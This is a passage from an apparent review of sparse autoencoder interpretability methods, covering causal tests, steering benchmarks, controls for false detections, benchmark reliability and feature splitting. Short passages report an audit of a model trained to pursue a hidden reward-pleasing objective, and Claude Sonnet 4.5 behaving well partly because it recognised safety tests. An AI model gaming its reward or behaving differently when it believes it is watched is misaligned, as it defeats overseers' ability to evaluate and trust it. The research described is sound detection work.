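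Removing a latent tests what it contributes on ordinary text. Raising it far above its usual range, as was done with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, shows that the direction can control the output, but this is weaker evidence that the model normally uses it. If removing a latent has no effect, the model may not use it, or another latent or the reconstruction error may carry the same information.

The Arabic latent belongs to a one-layer model, where each latent's effect on the output is nearly linear. In a deeper model, later layers could cancel a latent's effect. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested this on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated from the weights which output tokens each dictionary direction should favour, and selected latents whose favoured tokens were closely related, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "ice". They removed, one at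 a time, 100 of these latents in each layer tested, and compared each with another latent of similar size that was active at the same position.

In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the selected latent changed the score of its most favoured token more than removing the comparison latent did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the selected latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents. So the network uses the selected latents, at least on the texts that activate them most, which were the only texts Liu and Deng used. But on average only about a quarter of the latents in each Gemma 2 layer met the selection criteria. The others may do something that a list of favoured words would not reveal, such as influencing which earlier tokens the model draws on.

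### Circuits made of latents

Explaining a behaviour also requires knowing how latents affect one another. Samuel Marks and colleagues traced such connections in 2024 and called the results sparse feature circuits. One of their test cases was subject-verb agreement, where a model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinet" with "is". If M is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", a latent's effect is the change in M when the latent takes the strength it has in the other sentence.

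Running the model once for every latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. For example, if M rises by 0.2 for each unit of a latent's strength, removing the plural information in that latent, which reduces its strength from 3 to 0, should lower M by about 0.6. Where this straight-line estimate was inaccurate, they averaged the gradient over several intermediate strengths. They kept the latents with the largest effects, replaced everything else with average values, and checked how much of the behaviour remained.

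In Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This is strong evidence that latents are more convenient units than neurons for describing such a computation.

The circuits contained reconstruction errors as well as latents. Marks and colleagues treated these errors as units of their own, and removing them from the residual stream severely damaged performance, so an explanation in terms of 100 components still depends on vectors that nobody has interpreted. The damage was smaller when they removed only the errors in the outputs of individual sublayers. Everything the model passes forward goes through the residual stream, so replacing it with a reconstruction at each layer repeatedly discards information.

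### Steering and detection

Even if a network uses a latent, other tools may work better for a practical task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

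The main simple method, difference in means, takes the average activation vector for texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average for texts that do not, and uses the result as a direction. Wu and colleagues had a language model write the training texts, 144 per concept, for a total of less than one cent. The detection test also included difficult negatives, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

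Detection was measured as the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. The difference in means averaged 0.94, and the autoencoder latents averaged 0.70. Choosing the latent that best detected each concept in the training texts, instead of relying on the published descriptions, raised the latents' average to about 0.92. The dictionary therefore usually contained a latent that could detect the concept, and much of the failure came from wrong or imprecise descriptions.

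For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 1 would score 1.2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average, steering with the difference in means scored 0.24, and steering with autoencoder latents scored 0.17. Choosing latents by how well they detected the concept did not help with steering.

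A latent that responds to a concept may not make the model express that concept. Arad and colleagues found in 2025 that latents rarely do both well, and proposed a score for how strongly a latent affects the output. Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a latent's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used Arad and colleagues' score in a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They matched Gemma Scope latents to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They discarded latents with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. These 50 latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but not as well as prompting.

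This shows that AxBench underestimated what the directions can do, but not that autoencoders are the better tool for a concept someone has already named. Jørgensen and Hansen needed labelled texts to find the right latents, and anyone with labelled texts can compute a difference in means directly. They also kept only the best matches, whereas Wu and colleagues had to steer towards whatever concepts they had sampled. The comparison with prompting also has a weakness, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

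### Probing

Probing means predicting a property of a text from a model's activation vectors. A standard probe is a linear classifier trained on the whole vector. A sparse probe uses only a few latents, which could help when data is scarce or unreliable, because it has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and made them harder by using few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Sparse probes outperformed standard methods on some tasks. To see whether this was useful in practice, the researchers used a selection procedure to choose the most promising probe for each task, first from standard methods alone and then with sparse probes added. Adding sparse probes did not consistently improve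 the results.

This is a fairer test than comparing average scores, because a method can be worse on average and still be useful on the tasks where it does better. The result is evidence against sparse autoencoders as a general aid to classification. It does not show that their latents represent nothing, since a standard probe can combine the same information from the whole activation vector.

### Finding what nobody has named

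AxBench and the probing study both start from a named concept. Defenders of sparse autoencoders answer that a dictionary is most useful when nobody knows what to look for. In 2025, Peng and colleagues advised researchers to use autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and other methods to act on known ones. Researchers need examples of a concept to compute a difference in means, but they can read through a dictionary's candidate concepts without choosing one beforehand.

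Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so the classifier mostly learned gender. They then inspected the latents it relied on and removed those related to gender. On balanced test data, accuracy rose from about 62 to 88 percent, and to 93 percent after retraining. Neither the removal nor the retraining used biographies of male nurses or female professors, although the researchers did know that gender was the problem.

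An audit by Anthropic in 2025 came closer to real discovery. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, pleasing the flawed system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the audit does not show how much the autoencoders contributed.

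Autoencoders used for discovery also need to be compared with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in datasets, but simple alternatives gave similar results. Movva, Peng and colleagues used an autoencoder to propose explanations for outcomes such as which headline attracts more readers. On three real datasets, their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives. Their autoencoder worked on numerical summaries of whole texts, so the result is about patterns in the texts, not how a language model works.

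The defenders' argument is a good reason to use methods that don't require a named concept, but sparse autoencoders are no longer the only such method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. The description replaces the latents, so nobody has to interpret thousands of them separately. On a test that required finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, automated investigators equipped with these descriptions did better than the baselines, in some cases even without the training data.

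### How laboratories use the method

Google DeepMind reduced its research on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after finding that linear probes detected harmful requests better, especially on data unlike the training examples. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes the team's wider move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on them.

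Sparse autoencoders can still contribute to such work. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. The model sometimes remarked during safety tests that it was probably being tested, so Anthropic looked for latents that had become more active on such tests during training. Latents for fake or suspicious content were among those that had grown most. Suppressing directions related to test awareness made the model misbehave more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour there depended partly on recognising the test. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

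In June 2026, Anthropic published work on a version called the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder. Its developers described sparse autoencoders in general as a valuable tool.

Some researchers now question whether a separate dictionary is necessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons, and that researchers can study most neurons directly. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

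These results weaken the original motive for sparse autoencoders, that neurons were uninterpretable. They are not directly comparable with Bricken and colleagues' low scores for neurons, because the models, the tools and the definition of a neuron's function have changed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), makes a similar point and calls the work solid but in some ways overstated. Neurons cannot replace dictionaries in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.

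Anthropic did much to establish the method, but its interpretability team has also moved away from its long-term aim of fully breaking networks down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) announced the change on December 3 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that the company needs to explain actual misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these translation tools on models in use, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main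 line of defence.

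## Telling real features from false detections

An astronomer who finds a faint spot in an image needs to know how often noise alone would produce one as bright. If the noise is Gaussian, an image of a million independent pixels and no sources will have about 1,350 pixels at least three standard deviations above the average, but only one such image in four will have a pixel at least five standard deviations above it. A threshold of five standard deviations therefore keeps almost all false sources out of a catalogue, though it also excludes faint real ones.

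Researchers can't do this calculation for a latent because a language model that reads the same text twice computes essentially the same activation vectors, so there is no detector noise to measure. False detections arise in other ways. A latent may track a regularity of the text that the network did not have to learn. Its direction may have changed little from its random initialization, or its description may fit an arbitrary direction just as well. Researchers test for these possibilities with controls, which are comparisons that lack something a real feature should depend on. If a control scores as well as the original, a high score does not show that the original has what the control lacks.

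### Descriptions that fit any direction

The problem with descriptions predates sparse autoencoders. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. For a given direction, they collected the ten sentences whose vectors extended furthest along it. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each set of ten, without knowing whether the set came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw of sentences.

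Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons and 27 of the 33 sets from random directions, but in only 4 of the 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. This suggests that the annotators were not simply imagining patterns, but that the neurons were no more meaningful than random directions. The model gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be close together and share a subject.

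The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly depend on the collection of text. For one neuron, those from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets.

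A list of a latent's strongest examples is therefore very weak evidence. Automated interpretability is stricter because it also tests the description on new texts, including some that activate the latent only weakly.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Even this stricter test can give high scores when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens really activated each latent. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models.

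Another control kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, and scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that random networks scored high because they still give a token the same starting vector each time it occurs.

A random layer also preserves sparse structure in its input. If the input is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, multiplying it by a random matrix A gives f₁(Aw₁) + f₂(Aw₂) + …, so the strengths f₁, f₂, … stay the same and the directions change. In toy experiments, random networks with nonlinear layers even made some data look sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine which of these two effects matters more in transformers.

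The average scores did not capture how many different tokens each latent responded to. Many latents from random networks responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent active on only one token and 3 bits for a latent equally active on eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, but it was generally lower in random networks and did not rise in this way. Only the trained networks had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

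A good average score is therefore not evidence that a dictionary has found something the network learned. But the experiment does not show that latents from trained networks are artefacts, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading.

### Random directions in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. They noticed that a JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80 percent of the variance after only 5 percent of its training, when most of its directions had hardly moved from their random starting points. They then built three controls:

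- a frozen decoder, whose dictionary directions stay random
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points
- a frozen encoder, whose reading vectors stay random

One of their tests, causal editing, uses facts such as "Paris is in France". It transfers selected latent strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active on average, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing accuracy is for a single latent, and random guessing would score 0.50.

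| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the trained autoencoder scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

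The conclusion is sound, but "random" needs qualifying, because the closest match on causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can consist of 0.8 times that starting point plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature direction is nearly perpendicular to a random starting point, so a latent under this constraint can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

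Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.31. The editing score was still 0.68, and it dropped to about 0.55 only when the directions could not move. So the test does respond to learned directions, but a small amount of learning is enough to score well.

The controls also freeze only some parameters and train the rest. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when to activate each latent, and a latent's description covers when it is active, not the direction it writes. A latent can therefore score high on interpretability with a meaningful encoder vector and a random decoder direction.

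This defence does not apply to the frozen encoder, where training sets only the thresholds and the decoder. About 30 percent of its latents still scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. The large number of latents probably explains part of its probing accuracy. If 73,728 latents had independent, normally distributed chance associations with a concept, the strongest would be more than four standard deviations above the average. Astronomers face the same problem when they search a million pixels for point sources.

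Across several layers, models and designs, the trained autoencoders did significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training usually improves these scores, but often by so little that a good score on its own means little.

### Clusters as a rival explanation

Good reconstruction is also possible if activation vectors simply form clusters. K-means clustering sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups and replaces each vector with the average of its group. This amounts to an autoencoder with exactly one active latent, always at the same strength. On small models such as GPT-2, K-means with a few thousand clusters explains roughly 70 to 90 percent of the variance. Good sparse autoencoders often exceed 90 percent, but they use dozens of active latents per token.

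High explained variance therefore does not show that vectors are sums of separate features, because they could instead fall into clusters. The two explanations differ more clearly in how they handle combinations of features. Three on-off features can occur in 8 combinations, so K-means needs 8 clusters to reproduce them exactly, while a dictionary needs 3 directions. With twenty such features, K-means needs more than a million clusters and a dictionary needs 20 directions. A decisive test would keep certain combinations out of the training data. A dictionary could rebuild them from directions it had learned from other combinations, but K-means would have no cluster for them.

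### How few latents an edit needs

A more demanding test counts how many latents researchers must change to alter a specific behaviour. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the parts of the model that do this. The repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first determine the answer.

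They first built a supervised dictionary from these facts. Its direction for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation vector for sentences where that is true, minus the average for all sentences. To change Mary to Anna, they subtracted one direction and added another:

h′ = h − u(Mary) + u(Anna)

The reference edit inserted the real activation vector from a sentence about Anna. The supervised edit led to the same prediction as the reference more than 80 percent of the time. This shows that a sparse dictionary for the task exists, and it provides a standard for judging the autoencoders.

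For an autoencoder, a search algorithm added or removed a limited number of latents to bring the activation vector as close as possible to the reference. The search did not use descriptions of what the latents mean, so a poor description could not affect the result. The number of latents must be limited because a large enough set of random directions can produce any change.

Autoencoders trained on the task's sentences could change the order of the names with two to six latents, and could change the other name to a small extent. Those with frozen random directions did much worse. So this test separates learned dictionaries from random ones, which the standard scores do poorly.

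The result is less encouraging for the autoencoders that researchers normally use, which are trained on general web text. These often needed 32 or more latents and performed about as well as the frozen versions trained on the task. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders thoroughly, and designs have improved since. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of freezing from that of training data, because the frozen versions were trained on the task's sentences and the general ones mostly on other text.

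Makelov and colleagues also found a clear case of a missed detection. In one part of the model, both names affected the output, but the autoencoders learned few latents for the repeated name and many for the other. The directions for the other name were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the autoencoders learned more latents for the repeated name.

### Bounding the share of false discoveries

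The controls so far mostly test whole dictionaries, but researchers often want to know which individual latents to trust. Radio astronomers can estimate how many of their detections are false by counting negative peaks. Symmetric noise produces negative peaks as often as positive ones, and real sources are positive. If a search finds 100 positive peaks above some height and 5 equally deep negative ones, about 5 of the 100 are probably noise.

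The knockoff method creates the same symmetry artificially. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to latents that might carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. The method has four steps:

1. For every latent, generate an artificial partner, the knockoff, without using the review labels. The knockoffs must have the same correlations as the latents, so that swapping any latent with its knockoff leaves the statistics of the whole set unchanged.
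2. Train one classifier to predict the labels from all latents and knockoffs together, with an L1 penalty on its weights.
3. For each latent, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the latent's weight. Call the difference W.
4. Choose the smallest threshold t at which 1 plus the number of latents with W ≤ −t, divided by the number with W ≥ t, is at most 0.1. Select the latents with W ≥ t.

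A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates the number of useless latents with strongly positive values. On average, no more than 10 percent of the selected latents should be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. At most 11 latents could have had a W of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have put the ratio over the limit.

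Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the examined latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. But failing the test does not show that a latent is noise or a spurious correlation. A latent for Arabic script, or one that duplicates another latent's information about sentiment, would fail and could still be a feature of the network. The test also uses no interventions, so it cannot show that the network uses the 129 latents that passed.

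The guaranteed 10 percent bound is also only approximate, because the knockoffs came from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariances as the latents. Real latents are often zero, and training selects for directions with this kind of non-Gaussian activity, so swapping a latent with its Gaussian partner does change the statistics. Nobody has measured how far off the bound is. The method is still better than picking the strongest correlations by eye, and knockoffs that matched the latents' real distribution would make it much more convincing.

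### Board games

All these methods work around the lack of a list of true features. For a network that plays a board game, researchers can write down much of that list in advance. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models trained on lists of chess and Othello moves, with no board in the input. The models still predicted legal moves with high accuracy, and linear probes could read the position of nearly every piece from their activations.

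For chess, the researchers listed all 768 facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3". They used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to measure how well a latent detects such a fact. Suppose a latent is active in 60 of the 100 positions with a white knight on f3 and in 20 positions without one. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75, its recall is 60/100 = 0.6, and its F1 score is 0.67.

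Coverage is the F1 score of the best latent for each fact, averaged over all facts. Board reconstruction uses only latents with a precision of at least 0.95 for some fact and measures how well these latents together recover the whole board.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
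| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because many latents are precise but narrow. A latent might respond to a knight on f3 only in one common opening. It would be a poor detector of the knight by itself, but it helps to recover the board when combined with others like it.

The random-network control does badly here, although it does well on ordinary text. This is probably because the list of moves does not directly contain the position of the pieces. The network has to compute it, which a random network has not learned to do. Properties that a network must compute are therefore better test cases than properties visible in single words.

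Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the list of facts themselves. If a network represented the board in other terms, a faithful dictionary would score poorly. But the linear probes show that the network encodes these facts, and the autoencoders recovered only part of that information.

### Artificial data

Artificial data is less realistic, but all its features are known. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders failed similarly.

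When some features were much rarer than others, every design explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features while the other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. A researcher could not have seen this difference from the explained variance alone.

This is a hard test, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one active latent for every fourteen in the autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. The failure rates may therefore not carry over to language models. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions came about as close to its trained version as the other designs' frozen versions came to theirs.

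### Can the benchmarks be trusted?

Developers of new autoencoders need tests that work on ordinary language models, and SAEBench has become the standard collection. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight measures and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Besides reconstruction, automated interpretability, probing and causal editing, the measures cover absorption, the removal of dangerous knowledge, and two tests that delete latents:

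- Spurious correlation removal turns the experiment with professors and nurses from the previous section into a score. It measures how much a biased classifier improves after losing the latents tied to the unwanted property.
- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents tied to one class, such as one profession. It measures how much more this harms the classifier for that class than the classifiers for other classes.

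Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders with better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably do better on other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed slightly worse than other designs but did best on five of the eight measures.

That conclusion depends on how reliable the measures are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the tests, including a newer version of probing that uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original 5 datasets. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two scores from single runs must be to show a reliable difference.

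| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Newer probing test, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in the frozen-direction experiment is small but probably real. But on targeted probe perturbation, one autoencoder would have to score almost twice as high as another for us to tell them apart with a single run of each.

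Chanin then trained 35 autoencoders, each with 4,096 latents, on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, some of them arranged in hierarchies. For comparison, Chanin built an oracle that contained the exact directions of the 4,096 most common features and returned their exact strengths. With the usual setting of 10 deleted latents, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders on spurious correlation removal. The test used only features that the oracle contained, so its missing features don't obviously explain the low score.

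With 500 deleted latents, better autoencoders tended to score worse on the same test, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between the score and the dictionary's true quality. For targeted probe perturbation with 10 deleted latents, the correlation was about zero. On Gemma 2 2B, scores on both tests with 500 deleted latents also fell during training, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both tests.

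Probing did better, as its scores rose with the true quality of the dictionary. Rank correlations were between about 0.5 and 0.9 in most settings. But probing cannot distinguish good dictionaries from very good ones. With 16 latents per probe, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, while the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check automated interpretability or causal editing in this way, because both need real language.

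Even the sound tests are unreliable for the small differences that developers usually want to measure. Chanin trained four variants of one design that differed in a single setting, each from three random starting points. On several measures, including the original probing test with one latent, a different variant scored best for each starting point. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from chance, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

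Earlier sections reported that deleting ICA components affects a topic more selectively than deleting autoencoder latents. That finding comes from the kind of test that failed the audit, so there is now little reason to trust it. Those sections also reported a rough tie between K-SVD and newer autoencoders, which may mean that the methods are equally good, or only that SAEBench cannot measure the difference between them.

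## Feature splitting and the number of features

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. For example, in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a small dictionary had a single latent for base64 text. A larger dictionary had three in its place: one for letters in base64 strings, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

Splitting can also occur within a single dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tests for it by predicting a known property from the k most useful latents and then from k + 1. If the extra latent clearly improves the prediction, the property is probably split. For example, in a dictionary with 16,000 latents, two latents corresponded to words beginning with "L".

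A larger dictionary may separate features that a smaller one had blended, just as a sharper telescope can reveal that one star is two. But extra latents may also lower the training loss without matching anything finer in the network, much as fitting one star on a grid of candidate positions can split it into two. Ever larger dictionaries should approach a complete list of features if splitting reveals finer ones, but if it only lowers the loss, the list could keep growing past the number of real features.

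### More latents than sources

Makelov and colleagues constructed artificial data with no structure finer than two round clusters. The clusters lie in 100 dimensions and are centred on μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. Each data point is one of the two centres plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every dimension. The natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing towards each centre, and autoencoders with only two latents learn it when the sparsity penalty is suitable.

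They compared the best dictionary of this kind with one of 1,000 latents whose directions they drew at random from the same two clusters. The random dictionary had the lower total loss at every penalty they tested. They estimated the loss for unlimited data, so overfitting to a small sample does not explain the result. When they trained autoencoders with many latents on the clusters, the autoencoders also learned solutions with many active latents.

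The extra latents probably help by fitting the noise. The average squared length of the noise is 100, compared with 4 for a cluster centre. Two latents on the line through the centres can reconstruct the noise only along that line, while a thousand can capture a little of it in every direction. The example proves that splitting does not always reveal finer structure, but it does not show how often it fails to in language models, whose activations may not contain such noise.

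Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, using their sentences about Mary and John. The order of the names has only two possible values, but their autoencoders often spread it over ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common, and the sets barely overlapped. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds or data learned similar latents more often than chance would explain, so the split was not just an accident of training. Makelov and colleagues add that the split may not be a mistake, because the sparsest description of what the model represents might not include the order of the names.

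### Transplanting latents

In the two-cluster example, the experimenters knew the right answer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied dictionaries for which the right answer is unknown. They asked whether autoencoders find a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further.

Researchers tested completeness by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Adding a latent for a feature the smaller dictionary lacks reduces the reconstruction error. If the smaller dictionary already reconstructs the feature, adding a second latent for it increases the error, because a feature present at strength 1 is then reconstructed at strength 2.

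In one study, researchers trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, and adding these to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", which the smaller dictionary had no latent for. The other latents mostly duplicated those in the smaller dictionary, so they helped only when they replaced their counterparts. Enlarging a dictionary therefore adds new information as well as dividing up what the smaller one had.

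Some of the duplicates resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they were combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate why training might produce combinations, using the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary would represent a blue square with one active latent instead of two, and with a smaller L1 penalty, as in the earlier example of rival dictionaries, even though the network has only the six simpler features.

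Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of the first. They used the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary as data and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 latents, with an average of four active for each direction. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time.

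The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the dictionary directions. By comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5 percent of a random vector in 768 dimensions. The dictionary directions therefore share parts, and these parts resemble the latents of smaller dictionaries.

The Einstein latent could still be more than a combination. A separate Einstein feature would often occur with a scientist feature, as "Christmas" does with "December", so the two directions might well overlap. The parts also leave 45 percent of the variance unexplained, and some of this could be specific to Einstein. A more direct test would remove only the unexplained part of the direction and check whether the model still produced facts about Einstein that do not apply to other German scientists.

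Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes for each task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, but larger dictionaries should have an even stronger tendency to learn combinations of features, because they have more room for them.

### A network that draws animals

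Suppose a network draws any animal on request. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture from these numbers alone. An autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because one active latent per drawing is sparser than fifty. A larger dictionary might also have a latent for "fat giraffe".

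These latents would have accurate descriptions, and raising the one for "giraffe" would make the drawing more like a giraffe, so they would pass many of the tests described in earlier sections. But the layers that draw the picture do not use the category "giraffe". Someone who set the fifty numbers by hand could make these layers draw a unicorn, even if the network had never seen one in training, and a list of animals would not explain why, however long it was.

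Unlike this network, a language model performs a huge number of tasks, and only a few of them matter for any one token. All the tasks together would need far more numbers than a layer has dimensions, so the model has to reuse its dimensions, and a sparse dictionary can help separate the tasks. A dictionary of limited size also has too few latents to use a thousand of them for animals, so it may do better with latents for the fifty numbers that the network actually uses.

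This reply works for small dictionaries, but a larger dictionary has room for the thousand animals. Past a certain size, splitting could replace the network's own variables with combinations it never uses. Nobody knows how much of a language model's computation resembles the animal network, so we can't say at what dictionary size this would happen.

### Features on a curve

We could count the fifty numbers as fifty features or as one feature with fifty dimensions. But some features clearly need more than one dimension, such as the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in a group of GPT-2 latents in 2024. A single direction can't represent this circle because it would put the days in a line, with a first and a last.

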